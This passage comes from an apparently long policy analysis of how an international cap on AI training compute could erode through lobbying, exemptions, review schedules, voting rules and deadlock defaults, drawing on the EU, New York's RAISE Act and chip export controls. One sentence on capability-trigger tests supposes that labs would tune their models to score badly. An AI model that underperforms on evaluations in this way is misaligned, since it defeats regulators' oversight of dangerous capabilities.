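National Law Review warns companies not to mistake this for a general pause. Lawmakers postponed only duties that companies did not yet have to follow. They repealed nothing already in force and added two bans that apply from 2 December 2026 (*Digital Omnibus on AI* counts ten prohibited practices, up from eight). This is only one case, but it is a bad sign for a cap that falls every year, because each future cut is a duty that nobody has to follow yet. If members postponed a cut by sixteen months, as the EU did with its duties for stand-alone systems, the capped labs' effective compute would grow 4.3-fold in the meantime at threefold annual progress and 11-fold at sixfold.

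New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the largest models, in June 2025. The bill required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a rewrite that copied a weaker Californian law almost word for word (Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025), and reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). Industry groups that had held fundraisers for her pressed hard for the changes (eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*).

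Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators promised to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (AlgeriaTech, *What the RAISE Act Does*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the main changes. The original bill used compute to decide which developers faced the strictest duties, whereas the amended law applies them to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The amendments also cut the maximum fine to $1 million for a first offence, which is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue, and to $3 million for later offences.

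The legislators saved some of the bill. Hochul had wanted to give developers fifteen days to report an incident, but the final law kept the bill's limit of 72 hours. It also created an enforcement office, which developers pay for through fees, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The law is weaker than the original bill but stronger than California's law.

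A revenue test would make a compute cap ineffective, though it may be reasonable for a law about safety plans. A national laboratory may earn nothing from customers, and a start-up can raise billions before it sells anything. Either could train a model with 10^27 FLOP without meeting the definition of a large developer.

A subtler way to weaken the cap is to change how it counts low-precision operations. Chips can work with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are faster and often good enough for training. Miotti, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. If regulators treated four 8-bit operations as equal to one 32-bit operation, a lab could do 4 × 10^25 8-bit operations under a cap of 10^25 FLOP. If those operations trained a model nearly as well, the catch-up time in the starting case would drop from 4.2 years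 to 2.9. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either 16-bit equivalents or the total number of operations, whichever is higher, but a lobbyist could reopen it by getting a few words deleted from that definition.

The United States has both tightened and loosened its rules on selling chips to China. In October 2022 it restricted exports of chips above certain speeds, and Nvidia responded by making versions for China with slower connections between chips. A year later Washington tightened the rules to cover those versions too. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, and by July it had agreed to grant licences. That December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. Exame notes that Nvidia's latest lobbying disclosure lists export controls among its subjects.

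Exemptions for good causes are the hardest to refuse. Under the MIRI draft, an exempt medical or self-driving project may train above the ban threshold if the treaty's technical body oversees it. But a medical model that reads research papers, plans experiments and writes code is close to a general model. Miotti's draft covers both civilian and military systems. If a treaty exempted armies, the joint lab's hundredfold lead over a military lab would last only until that lab completed its own training run of 10^27 FLOP. Other members would want the same exemption.

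Enforcement can be weak even if the rules on training don't change. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors can visit a suspected site at short notice, in what is called a challenge inspection, only if every member of an Executive Council agrees. The council starts with just the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Governments can also settle for promises from companies. On 29 September 2026 executives of six American technology companies agreed at the White House to internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, commitments that Trump called "morally binding", according to Infobae.

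### Whether any lab should be exempt

Any exemption raises the question of why the joint lab should have one. The MAGIC paper, which Miotti co-wrote, exempts a joint lab from the cap, but his draft treaty exempts no lab, and one critic of the MAGIC exemption has argued against ever adding one. If training runs just above the cap are safe, states will want to do them too, and if they aren't, they are no safer when the joint lab does them. The critic thinks people could accept a rule with no exceptions, even for curing cancer, but would not accept being told that something is too dangerous for them and will instead be built by a more responsible group that they can't control.

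The best reply is that the danger depends not only on the size of a run but also on how many labs do such runs, and whether a lab that sees a warning sign can stop without falling behind its rivals. Suppose every run above the cap has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whoever carries it out. If twenty labs each do one such run a year for five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 per cent. If only the joint lab does one a year, the chance is 5 per cent. A lab without rivals can also pause between runs, which is why MacAskill says he would accept an earlier AGI if it meant developers could stop and start.

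This reply works only if the risk of each run is fairly low. If each run has a 50 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, five runs by a single lab have a 97 per cent chance, and keeping the other labs under the cap hardly helps. Scher and colleagues think that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI, so they would have everyone stop first. Their draft lists a "globally-monitored AI development project" as one possible condition for lifting the ban. The disagreement about the exemption is mostly about how dangerous the next large run is.

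The reply also depends on the joint lab keeping its promise to stop. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it withdrew the pledge for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. An exclusive lab would have such a lead, at least for the first few years, which would make its promise easier to keep. As the capped labs caught up, the exclusive lab would have the same reason as Anthropic to drop its promise.

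Every harmless run by the joint lab strengthens the capped labs' case for a higher cap. The regulator can answer that the joint lab's precautions made the run safe. A capped lab can then offer to adopt the same precautions, and the regulator has to explain that twenty careful labs are still more dangerous than one. That argument is sound but hard to win with in public, especially against a company that offers jobs. Sharing the joint lab's profits and models with other countries makes exclusion easier to accept, but it doesn't answer the capped labs' complaint.

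### How often to review the cap

Even if nobody obtained an exemption, the cap would loosen, because the capped labs' effective compute grows by a factor of g^T over the T years between reviews.

| Time between reviews | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 years | 9 | 36 | 100 |
| 5 years | 243 | 7,776 | 100,000 |

The parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every five years. If the cap were reviewed on that schedule, the joint lab's hundredfold lead would be gone before the first review, even if progress were threefold a year (g = 3). With a review every two years, a joint lab that had stayed at its first model would still have an elevenfold lead over its opponents' best methods at g = 3, but less than a threefold lead at g = 6.

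Regulators could allow for the drift by setting the cap low at the start of each period. With a two-year period and threefold progress each year, the cap would start at about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so that the labs reach an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP just before the next review. The capped labs would correctly object that this is stricter than necessary for most of the two years.

Under Miotti's draft, governments negotiate revisions to the cap at a conference in Geneva, held one year after the treaty takes effect and at least once a year after that. The draft states that dangerous systems will need less compute over time, but its articles on reviewing the threshold don't oblige the conference to lower it and contain no voting rule. Negotiation is also slow. The EU needed eight months to turn a proposal for delay into law, and in that time effective compute doubles if progress is threefold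 a year and more than triples if it is sixfold. More frequent reviews would reduce how much effective compute grows between revisions, but each conference gives lobbyists a date to prepare for and another opportunity to ask for exemptions.

An automatic formula could cut the cap by a fixed factor every year without a vote, but regulators would have to choose the factor. If they cut the cap threefold a year and efficiency rises sixfold, the capped labs' effective compute still doubles every year, and they reach the joint lab's first model in 6.6 years. If efficiency rises only twofold, the rule tightens the cap unnecessarily, and after four years the labs have a fifth of the effective compute they started with.

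Lobbyists would concentrate on the estimate of g, for which they could cite very different figures. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57 a year, a cap of 10^25 would fall to 1.6 × 10^24 after four years. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would fall to 10^21. An agency could measure progress itself by training a model of the same size each year with the best published methods, but this would miss any methods the capped labs keep secret. A formula also can't account for breakthroughs in advance. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which equals almost two years of cuts at the threefold rate.

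The third possibility is to lower the cap when tests show that the capped labs' models have reached a certain ability. This trigger comes closest to what regulators care about, and a demonstration that a model can help build a weapon would persuade more voters than a graph of algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can yet predict capability reliably before training.

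A trigger therefore has to be set well below the dangerous level. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that danger begins at an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. If regulators test every six months and need another six to agree on a cut, the capped labs can keep improving for up to a year after they pass the trigger. If effective compute grows sixfold in that year, the trigger has to be at a sixth of the dangerous level, or 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and labs starting at 10^25 would pass it within four months. The labs would also have a reason to make their models score badly on the tests, and they could do so with the skills developers already use to tune models for benchmarks.

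Combining a formula, tests and meetings of members looks better than relying on any one of them. The formula could handle ordinary progress, the tests could catch sudden jumps, and members could meet to correct the formula when it is wrong. The MIRI draft already includes some of this. Its technical body would evaluate the medium-sized models it monitors, use the results to adjust the thresholds, and pause a whole class of training runs if it saw worrying abilities.

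### Who decides, and what happens when they can't agree

In the Forethought note, countries vote in proportion to their equity, and the United States holds 52 per cent. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need the double two-thirds approval, so at least six of the nine founding members have to agree. These include releasing a model, enforcing the agreement and amending the treaty. They don't include approving individual runs above the cap of 10^27 FLOP or changing the cap, which the note's treaty text leaves "up to Intelsat for AGI".

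The natural reading of the treaty is that the United States could raise the cap, or let an American company exceed it, without any other country's consent. Lobbyists would then need to persuade only the US government, where lobbying disclosures are already setting records. One could argue, however, that changing a number in the treaty is an amendment and so would need other countries' consent.

Companies may buy part of the 23 per cent of equity set aside for later investors, but without votes. If they bought all of it and the project counted only equity that carries votes, America's voting share would rise further, to 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. That is just over two thirds, so the founding members' agreement would be the only check on Washington's major decisions.

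Scher and colleagues propose letting the head of a technical body change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it by consensus. The head would be harder to lobby than a legislator because they wouldn't have to win elections or raise campaign money, but the Council would appoint them for four years and could recall them. Each country that later joined the Council would add another veto.

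The rule for failed talks matters more than the rule for successful ones, because two rivals will often fail to agree. The table shows the capped labs' effective compute after four years without any agreement, under three possible defaults. The capped labs start at 10^25 FLOP, and the joint lab's first model is at 10^27.

| If the members don't agree | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The old cap stays | 8.1 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^28 |
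| The cap keeps falling threefold a year | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| The cap expires | no legal limit | no legal limit |

Under the MIRI draft, the old cap stays if a government vetoes a cut. A government that wants its labs to catch up can therefore block every cut, without persuading anyone, and let algorithmic progress close the gap. Scher and colleagues rely on a research ban to keep that progress slow, but the same vetoes apply to what the ban covers. If the cap instead kept falling unless members agreed to stop it, the veto would protect the joint lab's lead, because a government that wanted more compute would have to persuade the others.

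MacAskill's treaty is only an interim arrangement, and it doesn't specify whether the cap continues if members miss the deadline for replacing the treaty. Any member that expected to gain if the cap expired would have a reason to prolong the negotiations.

A strict default is risky because it would keep cutting the cap during a deadlock even if algorithmic progress had stalled. After four years, the cap in the second row would fall to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty could stop the automatic cuts at a floor, below which members would have to vote for each further cut. A country may also prefer to withdraw and attempt a breakout if its labs lose more from the falling cap than the country gains from membership. The automatic cuts would also face the pressure that Europe's lawmakers gave in to six days before their deadline.

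The treaty could require the same vote to postpone a cut as to release the joint lab's weights, which is MacAskill's double two-thirds rule. The United States could then no longer postpone a cut with its own 52 per cent of the votes. It would need nearly 15 percentage points more and the consent of at least five other founders. American negotiators might well refuse such a clause. MacAskill gave the United States a majority because he thought the project would be more feasible if Washington could decide most questions alone.
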